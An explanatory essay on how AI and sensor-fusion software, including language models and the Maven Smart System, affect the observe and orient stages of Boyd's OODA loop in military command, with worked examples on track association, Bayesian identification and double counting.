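# How AI changes the observe and orient stages of the OODA loop in military decision-making

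## Boyd's decision cycle and its first two stages

The OODA loop models decision-making in conflict as a continuous cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. John Boyd (1927–1997), a fighter pilot and colonel in the US Air Force, developed it from the 1970s until shortly before his death, and Western armed forces now routinely use its vocabulary to discuss command. Observing means taking in information about the situation, including the results of one's own actions. Orienting means interpreting that information using experience, culture and mental models that may themselves need revising.

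Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) in the observe and orient stages. The software collects reports from satellites, drones and radars, combines them and suggests an interpretation. Raska (2025) writes in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* that AI amplifies both stages, but warns that automating the loop may sideline orientation. Judging either claim requires knowing what Boyd meant by orientation, which he took about twenty years to set down.

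### From air combat to a theory of command

Boyd joined the Air Force in 1951, flew briefly at the end of the Korean War and then taught tactics for six years at the Fighter Weapons School. He and the mathematician Thomas Christie developed energy-maneuverability theory, a method of comparing two fighters across their whole range of speeds, altitudes and turns. According to Grant Hammond's introduction to *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), the posthumous edition of Boyd's briefings, every Soviet fighter turned out to be more maneuverable than its American counterpart.

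After retiring in 1975, Boyd returned to the question of why he had found the theory when other people knew far more aerodynamics. Richards and Rivera, in *The OODA Loop and Lean*, trace his first paper in retirement, "Destruction and Creation" (1976), to that question.

The essay explains how people form concepts and why they have to keep replacing them. In what Boyd called destructive deduction, a person takes several familiar concepts apart and forgets where the parts belonged. In creative induction, the person finds something that connects some of the parts and builds a new whole. Boyd later illustrated this with a snowmobile, which combines skis from a ski slope, an outboard motor from a boat, handlebars from a bicycle and rubber treads from a toy tank.

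Once a concept works, people stop looking for alternatives and refine it against finer and finer observations. Boyd argued that this inward effort must eventually worsen the concept's fit with reality, and he cited three results in support. Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system containing arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Werner Heisenberg showed that nobody can determine a particle's velocity and position exactly at the same time; Boyd wrote the limit as ΔV × ΔQ ≥ h/m, where ΔV and ΔQ are the uncertainties in velocity and position, h is Planck's constant and m is the mass. Under the second law of thermodynamics, disorder tends to rise in a closed system. Boyd concluded that nobody can check a system of ideas from inside it, so people have to step outside it and build a new one.

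Boyd's argument fails as a proof because the three results concern formal systems, particles and heat, and none of them applies directly to a staff studying a map. *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025), a largely sympathetic study, reports that critics have dismissed this use of science as argument by analogy. The practical claim can still stand without the scientific results. If a staff keeps refining its account of an enemy who has changed plans, the account will become more detailed and less accurate.

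The loop appeared in "Patterns of Conflict", a briefing that Boyd reworked between 1977 and 1986. It grew to 185 slides, according to Slightly East of New (2010), a website on Boyd's work by his collaborator Chet Richards. Boyd began with fighter combat, arguing that if a pilot can gain and lose energy faster than an opponent, the pilot can choose when to engage and can force an attacker to overshoot. He then argued more generally that a side should work at a faster tempo than its adversary or, "better yet", get inside the adversary's loop, so that the adversary cannot form an accurate mental picture of what is happening. His examples included American F-86 fighters against MiG-15s in Korea and the German attack on France in 1940.

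In "Organic Design for Command and Control" (1987), Boyd listed recent American fiascos, among them the evacuation of Saigon and the failed 1980 attempt to rescue hostages in Iran. He complained that the institutional response was more and better sensors, computers, displays, satellites and "fusion centers", all tied into one giant system. He thought this focus on hardware was mistaken. He argued that people who have met many varied situations together form similar mental images and can then cooperate with little explicit communication. He supported this with historical examples but never tested it.

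### The circle and the diagram

The best-known version of the loop is four words in a ring. Endsley and Jones (1997), in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, a report for the US Air Force, printed it that way and drew the usual lesson that a force should shorten its own loop and lengthen the enemy's. A year earlier, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff had made "OODA-loop dominance" an aim of long-term defense policy, by which they meant going through the four steps much faster than any opponent.

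Boyd never drew this circle, as Brown and Osinga point out, but he was partly responsible for it. Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop* notes that he was still describing a plain sequence as late as 1989. He used the phrase "OODA loop" by itself on only five of the 319 slides he made before his last briefing, and defined it on none, according to the count in Slightly East of New's *Deconstructing The Essence of Winning and Losing* (2025). He almost always wrote about operating *inside* somebody's loop.

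Boyd defined the loop in 1995 with a diagram in a four-slide briefing called "The Essence of Winning and Losing". Richards, who turned Boyd's pencil draft into a computer graphic, recalls that they repeatedly discussed the arrows inside the orientation box. Boyd worried most about the arrows running from new information and previous experiences into genetic heritage, presumably because learning does not change a person's genes. He eventually connected every element in the box to every other with solid arrows.

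In the finished diagram, observation takes in outside information, unfolding circumstances and the effects of one's own interaction with the environment. It feeds orientation, which feeds decision, which feeds action. Boyd labelled decision a hypothesis and action a test, and he drew feedback from both returning to observation. Two more arrows, missing from the popular circle, leave orientation under the label "implicit guidance and control". One runs back to observation and the other runs straight to action. (A printing error cut off part of the diagram in the 2018 edition of the briefings; Air University's *Errata* supplies the whole.)

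Five elements sit inside orientation. Boyd explained them very little, but their ordinary sense is clear enough:

- **Cultural traditions** are the habits and assumptions a person takes from a nation, a service or a regiment, such as a belief about how armies normally move.
- **Genetic heritage** covers inherited human capacities and limits, including how people see in the dark and how they react to fear.
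- **Previous experiences** supply the cases with which a person compares the present one.
- **New information** is whatever observation has just delivered.
- **Analyses and synthesis** are the taking apart and recombining of "Destruction and Creation". Through them a person can revise what tradition and experience suggest.

The arrow from orientation back to observation means that people's existing ideas influence where they look. An officer who expects an attack from the north sends patrols north, and will probably interpret an ambiguous rumble there as the sound of engines.

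The arrow to action covers cases in which recognizing a situation triggers a response without an explicit decision. Some evidence supports this shortcut. Endsley and Jones cite a study of 183 decisions by tactical commanders, 95 percent of which rested on recognition. In most of those, the commander matched features of the situation to a familiar type; in the rest, the commander built a story to explain the facts. Studies of fire commanders had similar results, with experts rarely comparing options. These findings describe how experienced people decide under pressure, but they do not show that the recognized answer is right, and a commander who misreads the situation will reach the wrong response just as fast.

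### Why orientation comes first, and what "getting inside" means

Boyd called orientation the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the main effort, because it shapes how people observe, decide and act. Each pass through the loop also shapes later orientation. Mistakes in orientation therefore tend to be harder to correct than mistakes in observation. If a sentry miscounts trucks, the next report can correct the count, but a staff that has misunderstood the enemy's purpose will tend to misread the next report as well.

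This also changes what it means to get inside an opponent's loop. The popular reading is that it means finishing the four steps first. Boyd's early slides, in which he recommends a faster tempo and advises compressing one's own time while stretching the adversary's, support this reading. His later remarks emphasize orientation. In 1988 he defined agility as the ability to move from one pattern of activity to another by changing one's orientation. Richards and Rivera found a similar note in the margin of his copy of a book on car manufacturing. Boyd wrote that Japanese firms were inside Detroit's loop because they understood both their own orientation and the Americans', while the Americans saw Japan only through their own.

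Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes a case in which side A prepares an elaborate deception over a long period, monitors what side B believes and reinforces B's mistake. B reacts fast, but in the wrong direction, until it meets events it cannot explain. Boyd would have credited A with the quicker loop even though B's cycles took less time, because A controlled the pace and shape of the action. Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, adds the example of insurgents who work at a slower tempo than a regular army and still hold the initiative. Price says the aim is to overwhelm the opponent's ability to make sense of events, causing uncertainty and doubt at first and, if all goes well, panic and chaos.

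So speed matters in Boyd's account, but only if orientation is roughly right. Brown and Osinga record the objection that his work shows confirmation bias and contains no test of the loop. They also cite the British officer J. P. Storr, who denies that OODA loops exist, since a real army runs many decision processes at once and at several levels. Endsley and Jones partly answer this objection by describing separate loops for crews, local commands and national staffs. Even so, the loop is more useful for describing where in a decision something changed than for predicting who wins.

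### Situational awareness

Researchers who study pilots and commanders tend to measure situational awareness, which is narrower than orientation. In 1988, Mica Endsley defined it as perceiving the elements in an environment, comprehending their meaning and projecting their status in the near future. She treats these as three levels. At the first level, a pilot notices an aircraft, its position and its heading. At the second, the pilot grasps what its presence means for the mission, and at the third, the pilot anticipates what it will do next.

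Endsley and Jones observe that a novice may perceive everything an expert does and still fall far short in putting it together. Mental capacity is often the bottleneck. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) names attention and working memory as critical limits. A review of airliner accidents involving pilot error attributed 31 percent to attention problems in acquiring data.

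Endsley and Jones present situational awareness as a more detailed description of observe and orient. Perception then corresponds roughly to observing, and comprehension and projection to orienting, although projection is also close to what Boyd called a hypothesis, which he put under decision. Situational awareness is what a person knows at a given moment, which a researcher can score by asking questions. Boyd's orientation also includes the process that produces this knowledge and the culture and experience behind it. Endsley's model treats mental models and expectations as factors that help or hinder awareness, whereas Boyd cared most about whether people could break them up and replace them. A person could score well on all three levels of situational awareness in routine conditions and still be unable to reorient when conditions changed.

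### A column of vehicles at night

Suppose a staff works by hand. At 02:10 an outpost reports engines and about a dozen dim lights moving south along a road. At 02:30 a patrol six kilometers farther south reports twelve vehicles. A clerk logs both reports and a soldier marks them on the wall map in grease pencil. The staff must decide whether they describe one column or two. A single column would have covered the six kilometers at 18 kilometers an hour, which is plausible on a dark road, so the staff draws one line with an arrowhead. This is observing, or perception in Endsley's terms, although drawing one line already involves some interpretation.

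Next the intelligence officer asks what the vehicles are for. This enemy has moved its reserves at night before, and everyone at headquarters expects an attack on a bridge nine kilometers beyond the patrol. The officer concludes the vehicles are reinforcements (comprehension) and will reach the bridge at about 03:00 (projection). That conclusion immediately affects observation, because the officer tells the patrol to watch for tanks behind the trucks and sends nobody to the town the column came from. The guards at the bridge hear the warning and lower the barrier as they have been drilled to do, without anyone weighing options.

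At 02:40 the patrol adds that the vehicles are unevenly spaced and have bedding piled on top. An officer attached to the idea that these are reserves will explain the bedding as camouflage. An officer who can drop that assumption will keep the facts about the vehicles, the road and the hour, and ask what else could connect them. Perhaps the town is emptying and these are families, in which case the same line on the map means the opposite of what the officer first thought.

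Real headquarters had many sources of information and still got things wrong. Boyd reproduced Martin van Creveld's account of the Israeli general Yeshayahu Gavish in the war of June 1967. Gavish's signals staff listened to his divisions' radio networks around the clock and reported in writing, a rear headquarters processed air reconnaissance, and officers in half-tracks followed two of the divisions and reported what they saw. He also listened to subordinate units himself, and once corrected an "entirely false" impression of the battle that was forming at a brigadier's headquarters. Any comparison with AI has to start from the fact that human headquarters made such errors too.

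A staff working by hand may also have too few people for the volume of messages. In the 1991 Gulf War, Endsley and Jones note, the command center had equipment to handle 152,000 messages a day. Software now does much of the clerk's work, in platforms such as the US military's Maven Smart System. The wall map has become a common operational picture, a shared, map-like display of friendly, enemy and civilian objects that a whole staff works from. Crews with different goals and experience may still understand the same data very differently. A decision-support system also does part of the intelligence officer's job. It processes the information and offers an assessment, for instance that the column is probably a supply unit, or a recommendation, and a person then decides.

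The evidence on AI therefore needs to show whether the software helps a staff know sooner and more accurately what is on the road, and whether it makes the staff right more often about who those people are and what they will do next.

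## How software turns sensor reports into a picture of the battlefield

Before a truck can appear as a symbol on a headquarters screen, software has to find it in the raw data, convert every report to the same time standard and map coordinates, work out which reports concern the same truck, track it as it moves and estimate what kind of truck it is. Engineers call this sensor fusion, which means combining reports from several sensors or sources into one estimate of what is where. Some software also estimates what a group of trucks is doing and whether the group threatens anyone.

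The usual terms for these steps come from a model developed in the late 1980s by the data fusion group of the Joint Directors of Laboratories (JDL), a US defense research committee. Steinberg, Bowman and colleagues (2023), who include some of the model's original developers, now define data fusion as "combining data to estimate entity states", where an entity can be anything from a radar pulse to an infantry brigade. The model divides the work into levels according to what the software estimates. The table applies the version in *Revisiting the JDL Data Fusion Model II*, by Llinas, Bowman and colleagues, to the column of vehicles from the previous section.

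| Level | What the software matches | What it estimates | The column at night |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, signal | Raw observations to features | Whether a signal is present | A warm patch in an infrared image |
| 1, object | Observations to objects | One object's position, movement and identity | A truck heading south at 18 km/h |
| 2, situation | Objects to other objects | How the objects are related | Twelve trucks traveling as one convoy |
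| 3, impact | Situations to each side's goals | Likely outcomes and what they would cost | Reinforcements at the bridge by 03:00 |

Level 4 covers the system's own performance, such as whether a sensor has drifted out of alignment. Older versions also included sensor control at this level.

The model doesn't require software to work through the levels in numerical order. Software can estimate a threat from a single object, and knowledge of a situation can help to identify an object in it. Steinberg and colleagues point out that machine learning can also infer a situation directly from measurements, without first producing a list of objects. The numbering has caused confusion. According to the preprint *Reclassifying Fusion*, at least ten naming schemes remain in use, and "Level 2" can mean situation assessment in one scheme and the merging of features in another.

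### Finding an object in the signal

To identify objects in images, developers train a computer vision model on pictures in which people have outlined and named objects. For each new frame of drone video, the model outputs a box around each possible object, a label such as "truck" and a confidence score meant to indicate how likely the label is to be right. Engineers choose a threshold, and the software discards detections that score below it. Lowering the threshold makes the software miss fewer trucks but report more sheds and rocks as trucks.

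Radar involves the same trade-off. The receiver picks up echoes from the ground, rain and vehicles, as well as noise from its own electronics. The software counts an echo as a detection only if it stands out enough from the background. With intercepted signals, software first has to separate the overlapping pulses of several transmitters and measure how each one is modulated before it can compare the pattern with a library of known radars. Steinberg remarks in *A Model for Situation and Threat Assessment* that enemy radars in effect report their identity and location, generally with no attempt to deceive.

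The list of labels matters as much as the threshold. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to apply AI to drone video. Microsoft, one of the companies building detection models for the project, found finer categories too hard and fell back on two, people and vehicles, the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson said in an interview for Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). An object sometimes covered as few as three pixels. Manson says the algorithms later improved. The episode still shows how a choice at level 0 or 1 limits every later step, because if the model outputs only "person", later steps cannot tell from that label whether the person is a soldier or a child.

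### From separate reports to one track

Reports from different sources rarely come in the same form. A camera gives pixels, a radar gives distance and direction, and an outpost gives a place name and a time. Llinas and colleagues call converting these reports to shared units, times and coordinates "common referencing", and they argue that every level of data fusion needs it.

Small calibration errors can make software report objects that don't exist. Suppose a drone and a radar are tracking a truck moving at 18 kilometers an hour, or five meters a second. If the drone's clock runs ten seconds ahead of the radar's, the two sensors will place the truck at points 50 meters apart, and the display may show two trucks. Engineers can calibrate a sensor using an internal signal, landmarks at known positions, or comparisons among many sensors. Steinberg notes that calibration is much harder in a network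 of sources that weren't designed to work together, where the software may have to estimate each source's reliability from the reports themselves. Calibration also doesn't protect against good decoys, such as an inflatable tank that looks real even in an accurate image.

The software then matches reports to objects, a step called association. Suppose it predicts a truck's position on the road with an error of 10 meters, and a new report arrives with an error of 5 meters. (These errors are standard deviations; if errors follow a bell curve, about two thirds are smaller than that.) The gap between the predicted and reported positions should then have a standard deviation of √(10² + 5²), or about 11.2 meters. A report 15 meters from the predicted position is 1.3 standard deviations away and could easily be the same truck. A report 60 meters away is 5.4 standard deviations from the prediction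 and almost certainly concerns something else. Software usually ignores pairings beyond a set distance, called a gate, and looks for the best combination of those that remain. In a column with 20 meters between trucks, several combinations may fit about equally well. If the software picks the wrong one, it mixes up two trucks' records and attaches a label such as "launcher" to the wrong vehicle.

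Once two reports belong to the same truck, the software can combine them. If their errors are independent, the best way is to weight each position by the inverse of its variance, the variance being the square of the error:

x = (x₁/σ₁² + x₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two positions, σ₁ and σ₂ are their errors, and x and σ are the combined position and its error. If the radar, with an error of 10 meters, puts the truck 1,020 meters along the road and the drone, with an error of 5 meters, puts it at 1,010, the drone's figure gets four times the weight of the radar's. The combined position is then 1,012 meters. The combined variance is 1/(1/100 + 1/25) = 20, which gives an error of about 4.5 meters, slightly smaller than the drone's error alone.

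The formula accounts only for random errors. If both sensors rely on the same map and the map is off by 30 meters, both positions shift by the same amount, but the formula still gives an error of 4.5 meters.

Repeating the calculation over time produces a track, a continuing record of one object's estimated position, movement and identity. The standard technique, the Kalman filter, predicts where the truck should be now from its last estimated position and velocity, then corrects the prediction with the new report, weighting each by its inverse variance as before. When the truck disappears under trees, the filter can only predict, so the error grows with every second and the gate has to widen, which makes it more likely that the wrong vehicles will fall inside it.

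The prediction also depends on an assumption about how trucks move. If the driver suddenly leaves the road, the next report may fall outside the gate, and the software may discard the only report showing that the truck left the road.

### Estimating what the object is

Software combines evidence about an object's identity using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability with new evidence. The result depends heavily on how common that type of object is.

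Suppose a region contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are missile launchers. A detector flags 90 percent of launchers and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else. It will flag 45 of the 50 launchers, and also 199 of the 9,950 other vehicles. Of 244 flagged vehicles, then, 45 are launchers:

P(launcher | flag) = (0.9 × 0.005) / (0.9 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.995) ≈ 0.18

A flagged vehicle has an 18 percent chance of being a launcher. The detector rarely makes a mistake about any single vehicle, but it checks so many vehicles that aren't launchers that most of its flags are false alarms.

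If a second sensor with the same error rates but independent errors looks at the 244 flagged vehicles, it will flag on average 40.5 of the 45 launchers and about 4 of the 199 others. A second flag therefore raises the probability that a vehicle is a launcher from about 18 percent to 40.5/44.5, or 91 percent. If the second sensor looks at the vehicle and does not flag it, the probability falls to about 2 percent. Defense One (2025) quotes an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency for analyzing imagery, who says analysts always look for corroboration before they call an identification positive.

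The starting figure of 50 launchers is an estimate of the enemy's forces, and the result is sensitive to it. If only 5 of the 10,000 vehicles were launchers, a vehicle flagged once would have a 2 percent chance of being one. With 500 launchers, the chance would be 70 percent. Confidence scores have a similar problem. If developers test the detector on images in which half the vehicles are launchers, 98 percent of its flags will be correct. If they adjust the confidence scores to match that test, the scores will be far too high in a region where launchers are rare, unless somebody corrects them.

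### When one report arrives twice

The jump from 18 to 91 percent is justified only if the second report is independent. Suppose a headquarters copies the drone's detection into an intelligence summary, an ally passes the summary on, and it comes back into the fusion system as a new report. Nobody has looked at the vehicle again, so the true probability is still 18 percent, but the software counts the copy as new evidence and shows 91 percent. Another copy would raise the displayed figure to 99.8 percent.

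Engineers call this double counting, "rumor propagation" or "self-intoxication", according to Llinas and colleagues. It corrupts positions as well. Two copies of a position with a 5-meter error combine into one with a stated error of 3.5 meters, although the truck is no better located than before. Double counting is hard to notice because it makes several sources seem to agree and lowers the stated uncertainty, so the picture looks better.

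The most direct protection against counting the same data twice is pedigree, the information a receiving system needs to process a message correctly, which is attached to that message. For a detection, this could include which sensor made it, when, and from which image. The software can then discard a report if its sensor, time and image match those of one it has already used. Another method is to send only a tracklet, a short piece of track computed from measurements that the sender has not shared before.

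Pedigree is often incomplete, particularly when reports cross between organizations. For position estimates whose dependence is unknown, engineers can use covariance intersection. In one dimension it replaces the earlier formula for the combined error with

1/σ² = w/σ₁² + (1 − w)/σ₂²

where w lies between 0 and 1. The two weights add up to one, so the software cannot count shared information twice. With errors of 10 and 5 meters, the best choice is w = 0, which simply keeps the better estimate and its error of 5 meters. If the reports really were independent, the user has given up the improvement to 4.5. In two dimensions the method can still gain something, for instance when one sensor is precise along the road and the other across it.

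These methods are weaker against reports that are separate but share a cause of error. For example, a drone might pass twice over a water tanker whose long cylinder resembles a missile tube. The two images are taken at different times, so a check for duplicates finds nothing wrong. But the feature that caused a false detection on the first pass may well cause another on the second. If a non-launcher with one false flag has a 50 percent chance of getting another, instead of 2 percent, then two flags mean a 29 percent probability that the object is a launcher, instead of 91 percent. To account for this, the software needs a record of which detection model produced each flag and a measurement of how often that model repeats its mistakes.

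### Where observing ends and orienting begins

Blaha's *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence* places levels 0 and 1 mostly in Boyd's observe stage. Orienting begins in earnest at level 2, when the software goes from listing vehicles to stating how they are related.

Most relationships of interest can't be sensed directly, so software has to infer them from what the objects are and do. If it has identified a fire-control radar with several missile launchers around it, it can infer an air-defense battery. From the battery, it can also suggest where undetected launchers should be, because batteries of that type normally have them. Steinberg's notation attaches a place, a time and a probability to every such statement, so software can in principle carry uncertainty from one level to the next.

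People define what counts as a relationship. Llinas and colleagues give the example of a convoy, which a designer might define as any cluster of vehicles moving together or as a whole that needs certain parts, such as a lead vehicle. The twelve vehicles on the night road would meet the first definition but might not meet the second. Neither definition would distinguish a supply unit from families leaving a town.

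Level 3 assesses what the situation means for each side's goals. Steinberg, following other researchers, treats a threat as a product of capability, opportunity and intent. Sensors help a good deal with capability, since an identified launcher has a known range, and with opportunity, since the software can calculate the distance to the bridge. Intent has to be inferred from behavior, intercepted messages, or assumptions about this enemy. One of Steinberg's slides shows level 3 as two OODA loops, "us" and "them", in which each side observes the other's actions. Assessing the impact means estimating what the enemy perceives and plans, and how our own actions would change that. This is close to what Endsley calls projection.

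The boundary between observing and orienting is blurred, because interpretation also affects lower-level results. The assumption of 50 launchers in 10,000 vehicles was part of orientation, and it strongly affected a level 1 result. If the software has inferred an air-defense battery, it may raise the probability that a blurred truck nearby is a launcher. A symbol on the screen that looks like a plain observation can contain several assumptions about the enemy.

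When a report conflicts with the current picture, either the world has changed or the picture was already wrong, and the software needs a way to tell which. Llinas and colleagues list the common principle that the revised picture should stay as close as possible to the old one. This is sensible for ignoring stray reports, but it would also lead an officer to explain away the bedding on the trucks as camouflage.

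### What a language model adds

These fusion systems produce tracks, labels and numbers. A large language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, lets people work with this material in ordinary sentences. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) write in *Stop Saying "AI"* that vendors advertise these models for concise briefings, draft reports and narrative explanations that are updated as the picture changes.

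A staff officer might ask for a summary of the night's reports or which vehicles passed the patrol after 02:00. Typically, the surrounding software first searches its databases for relevant entries and adds them to the model's input, and the model then writes an answer. The answer can fail because the search missed a report or because the model misstated one. The officer might also ask for a ranking, such as the ten most important vehicles on the map. If the officer doesn't define importance, the model's training and instructions will in effect determine what counts as important. The list will also contain ten vehicles even if fewer than ten matter.

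The text that the language model returns carries no calibrated probability. When probabilities are calibrated, about 85 percent of the statements rated at 85 percent turn out to be true. A language model computes probabilities as it writes, but they measure how likely each word or word fragment is to come next, not how often claims about convoys are correct. The model may write that the column is "probably a supply unit" because intelligence reports contain many sentences like that, and the word "probably" does not reflect a tested frequency. If the officer asks for a percentage, the model generates the number the same way it generated the sentence. Combining the probabilities of the words does not solve the problem either, because the same claim can be worded in many ways and each wording gets only part of the claim's probability.

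Testers can compare a model's stated percentages with known answers to one type of question and correct them. They have to do this before anyone relies on the percentages, and the correction may not hold for a new enemy or a new kind of report. The detector in the launcher example was easier to judge because its 90 percent and 2 percent were frequencies that a tester could count.

Summaries can also lead to double counting. If the drone's detection, the intelligence summary and the ally's message reach the model as separate documents, it may write that "multiple sources indicate a launcher", even though all three documents rest on the same detection. Unless the model's summary links back to the original reports, readers can't trace where the claim came from and discover the mistake. The summary may then enter the system as yet another report.

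### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-assisted platform for intelligence, targeting and command, combines many of these functions. "Maven" also refers to the wider program and its detection models. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is the fullest public account. It distinguishes Project Maven, which produces software that recognizes objects in images, among other things, from the Smart System, which displays those detections with many other kinds of data. Palantir, a data-integration company, builds the Smart System. According to Manson, companies such as Microsoft and Amazon Web Services make the recognition models.

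Official descriptions are clearest about the inputs. According to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's computer vision software detects, identifies and characterizes objects in imagery and video, then feeds the results to other platforms and directs analysts to unusual activity. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the Smart System used in the 2026 war with Iran combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one operating picture, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Text makes up a large share of the inputs. Defense officials put the volume at about 6 million pages a day, according to a Defense News report relayed by UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*. CSIS cites Manson's finding that the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources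 in 2024.

The user sees a map, which Manson compares to "Google Earth for war." White dots mark objects on the terrain, each with its coordinates, its elevation, what it is and whether it is friendly or hostile. In live video, a yellow box surrounds each potential target. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026), which draws on Palantir's public demonstrations, adds that blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. These outlines are only as current as the records behind them, and whether those records are up to date became a serious question after a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran.

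From the same screen, a user can compare aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order an attack. These tasks belong to the decide and act stages of the OODA loop. The interface does not use the JDL levels to mark this shift, and a user can go from a level 1 detection to a choice of weapon in a few clicks.

The gain in observing is most believable where the software replaces clerical work. Stanley said in March 2026 that Maven had replaced "eight or nine" systems; by September, the count quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) was "six, eight, ten". *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (Stenson, 2026), an official Army article, describes how Maven automates tasks that soldiers used to perform on older command-post software. The Marine Corps has replaced its manual procedure for situation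 reports with a Maven application. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. He was speaking from memory and has a stake in the project, and no published measurement accompanies his figures. Officials now count more than 100,000 users, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

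The language model sits in a separate layer, Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, between the user and the platform's data. Most of the detail about this layer comes from Palantir. Unpublished company documents that CSIS reviewed describe one tool for analyzing documents that users upload, another that provides interactive assistants with access to an organization's information, and a third for building functions around a language model without writing code. Sean Batir, a former NGA technology chief for Maven, described a more ambitious use to Manson, saying the models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and find patterns across thousands of detections. Those tasks fall under levels 2 and 3 of the JDL model. Klare adds that commanders can have the system list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance.

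Until 2026 the model in this layer was Claude, made by Anthropic. The Pentagon began replacing it after a dispute over limits on its use. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the move was nearly complete. Palantir says that its software works with models from many suppliers. The map would look the same with a different model, but any tests of how the old model summarized or ranked reports would have to be repeated with the new one.

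People still check the labels that the recognition software assigns, look for corroboration and approve targets. Official accounts describe human review of the detections, and Palantir says in The News International's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system* that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. Because the platform lets analysts confirm or reject a label, CSIS concludes that it can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor". That conclusion goes further than the evidence CSIS offers, since the feature shows only that analysts can check labels, not how long they spend checking or how often they reject one. The Army is preparing a standard eight-hour hands-on course for operators.

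Some caution about all of these descriptions is reasonable. Wood and colleagues observe that journalists often seem to repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny, and officials who promote a program have reasons to praise it. Neither CSIS nor NGA explains how the platform combines evidence or says whether it records which reports share an origin, though this matters most for the launcher example. An analyst who finds two matching detections on the map would need to open both to see whether they came from the same image.

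## The argument over whether machines can orient

Software can mark and label a convoy on a commander's map within seconds and suggest its purpose. Military writers disagree about whether this counts as orienting, and about what happens to a staff that relies on it. Their arguments rest mostly on reasoning and examples, with few measurements, so the best way to judge them is to examine the assumptions each one requires.

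### The case for acceleration

Supporters of automation argue that machines can shorten the observe and orient stages and leave commanders more time to think. *Will AI-Driven “Super-OODA Loops” Revolutionise Military Strategy and Operations?* (2025), Michael Raska's commentary for RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, predicts that within two decades armed forces will run loops faster than any person could. Raska points to Ukraine, where AI takes seconds to search drone footage that might take a human operator hours. He also warns that enemies could feed such systems decoys and false data.

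Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, explain how software would save time. It first "condenses" video, reports and other raw material into databases that record connections between people, places and events. It then "distills" those databases into a few recommendations for each commander. Instead of 40 reports about collapsed bridges, a battalion commander would get one message with the news that the main supply route is cut and a recommended alternative.

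The argument needs three premises:

- Staffs receive more information than they can use.
- Software can cut it down without losing anything important.
- Commanders will use the time they save to think.

The claim about overload is the best supported. Matei and Reed cite a review of research in which decisions improved as people got more information, but worsened beyond a certain point.

Whether software can safely filter information depends on whether the commander knows in advance what will matter. In one process that Matei and Reed describe, the commander and staff choose three to five questions, and the software monitors the information for answers. A simple rule can raise an alert when a bridge collapses. For harder questions, such as whether the enemy's posture has changed, people and software work out the answer together. But in the earlier example of the night column, the most important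 fact was the bedding on the trucks, and an officer who expected enemy reserves would have been unlikely to choose a question about bedding.

There is little evidence about how commanders use the time AI saves. Matei and Reed cite a simulation by systems-engineering students at the US Military Academy, in which AI decision aids cut the time from detecting a target to firing on it from 11.0 to 7.7 minutes. That matters when targets move, since a truck at 18 kilometers an hour covers 3.3 kilometers in 11 minutes and 2.3 in 7.7. But the students used the saved time to fire earlier rather than to think. The article gives no figure showing whether they understood their targets any better.

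Matei and Reed propose measures with a similar problem, because a system can score well on them while being wrong. They would score orienting by "fusion latency", the time it takes to turn raw inputs into decision-ready data, and track trust by how often commanders adopt recommendations. A system that mislabels a column of families as "reinforcements" within two seconds would score well on fusion latency, and its trust score would rise if the commander believed the label.

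In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, an essay from the US National Defense University, Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) give a better reason for wanting speed. They point out that the situation keeps changing while a staff works through the loop, so a decision can be right for circumstances that no longer exist. They don't think speed alone solves this, because the staff also has to keep its understanding up to date. In *Part 2* (2026), they propose that machines observe, orient and carry out orders continuously while people supervise, set limits and make every decision.

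The essays support this proposal with diagrams but no data. There is also a tension in giving orienting to machines while listing interpreting the situation among the jobs that people should keep. A commander would then keep the authority to decide but depend on the machine for the reasons behind each decision.

### From recognition to a confidence threshold

Sam White (2026), of the US Army War College, agrees that machines are speeding up the loop and worries about where this leads. White expects the loop to change in three stages.

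Observing and orienting merge into "recognition". The pilot of an F-35 fighter no longer compares radar, camera and datalink reports, because software combines them into a single picture on the helmet visor. The pilot then decides and acts as before.

Software then moves from recognition to anticipation, forecasting what the enemy will do next. White's examples include an AI-controlled test aircraft that positioned itself by anticipating human pilots' maneuvers, and software that uses past movements, supply routes and terrain to work out where an enemy will probably set up defenses.

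Finally, anticipating and deciding merge into prediction, leaving only "predict-act". The system calculates one outcome, attaches a confidence score and acts if the score passes a threshold. People choose the conditions beforehand and make no decision at the time. White worries most that such a system can act on a prediction without anyone understanding why the predicted event would happen.

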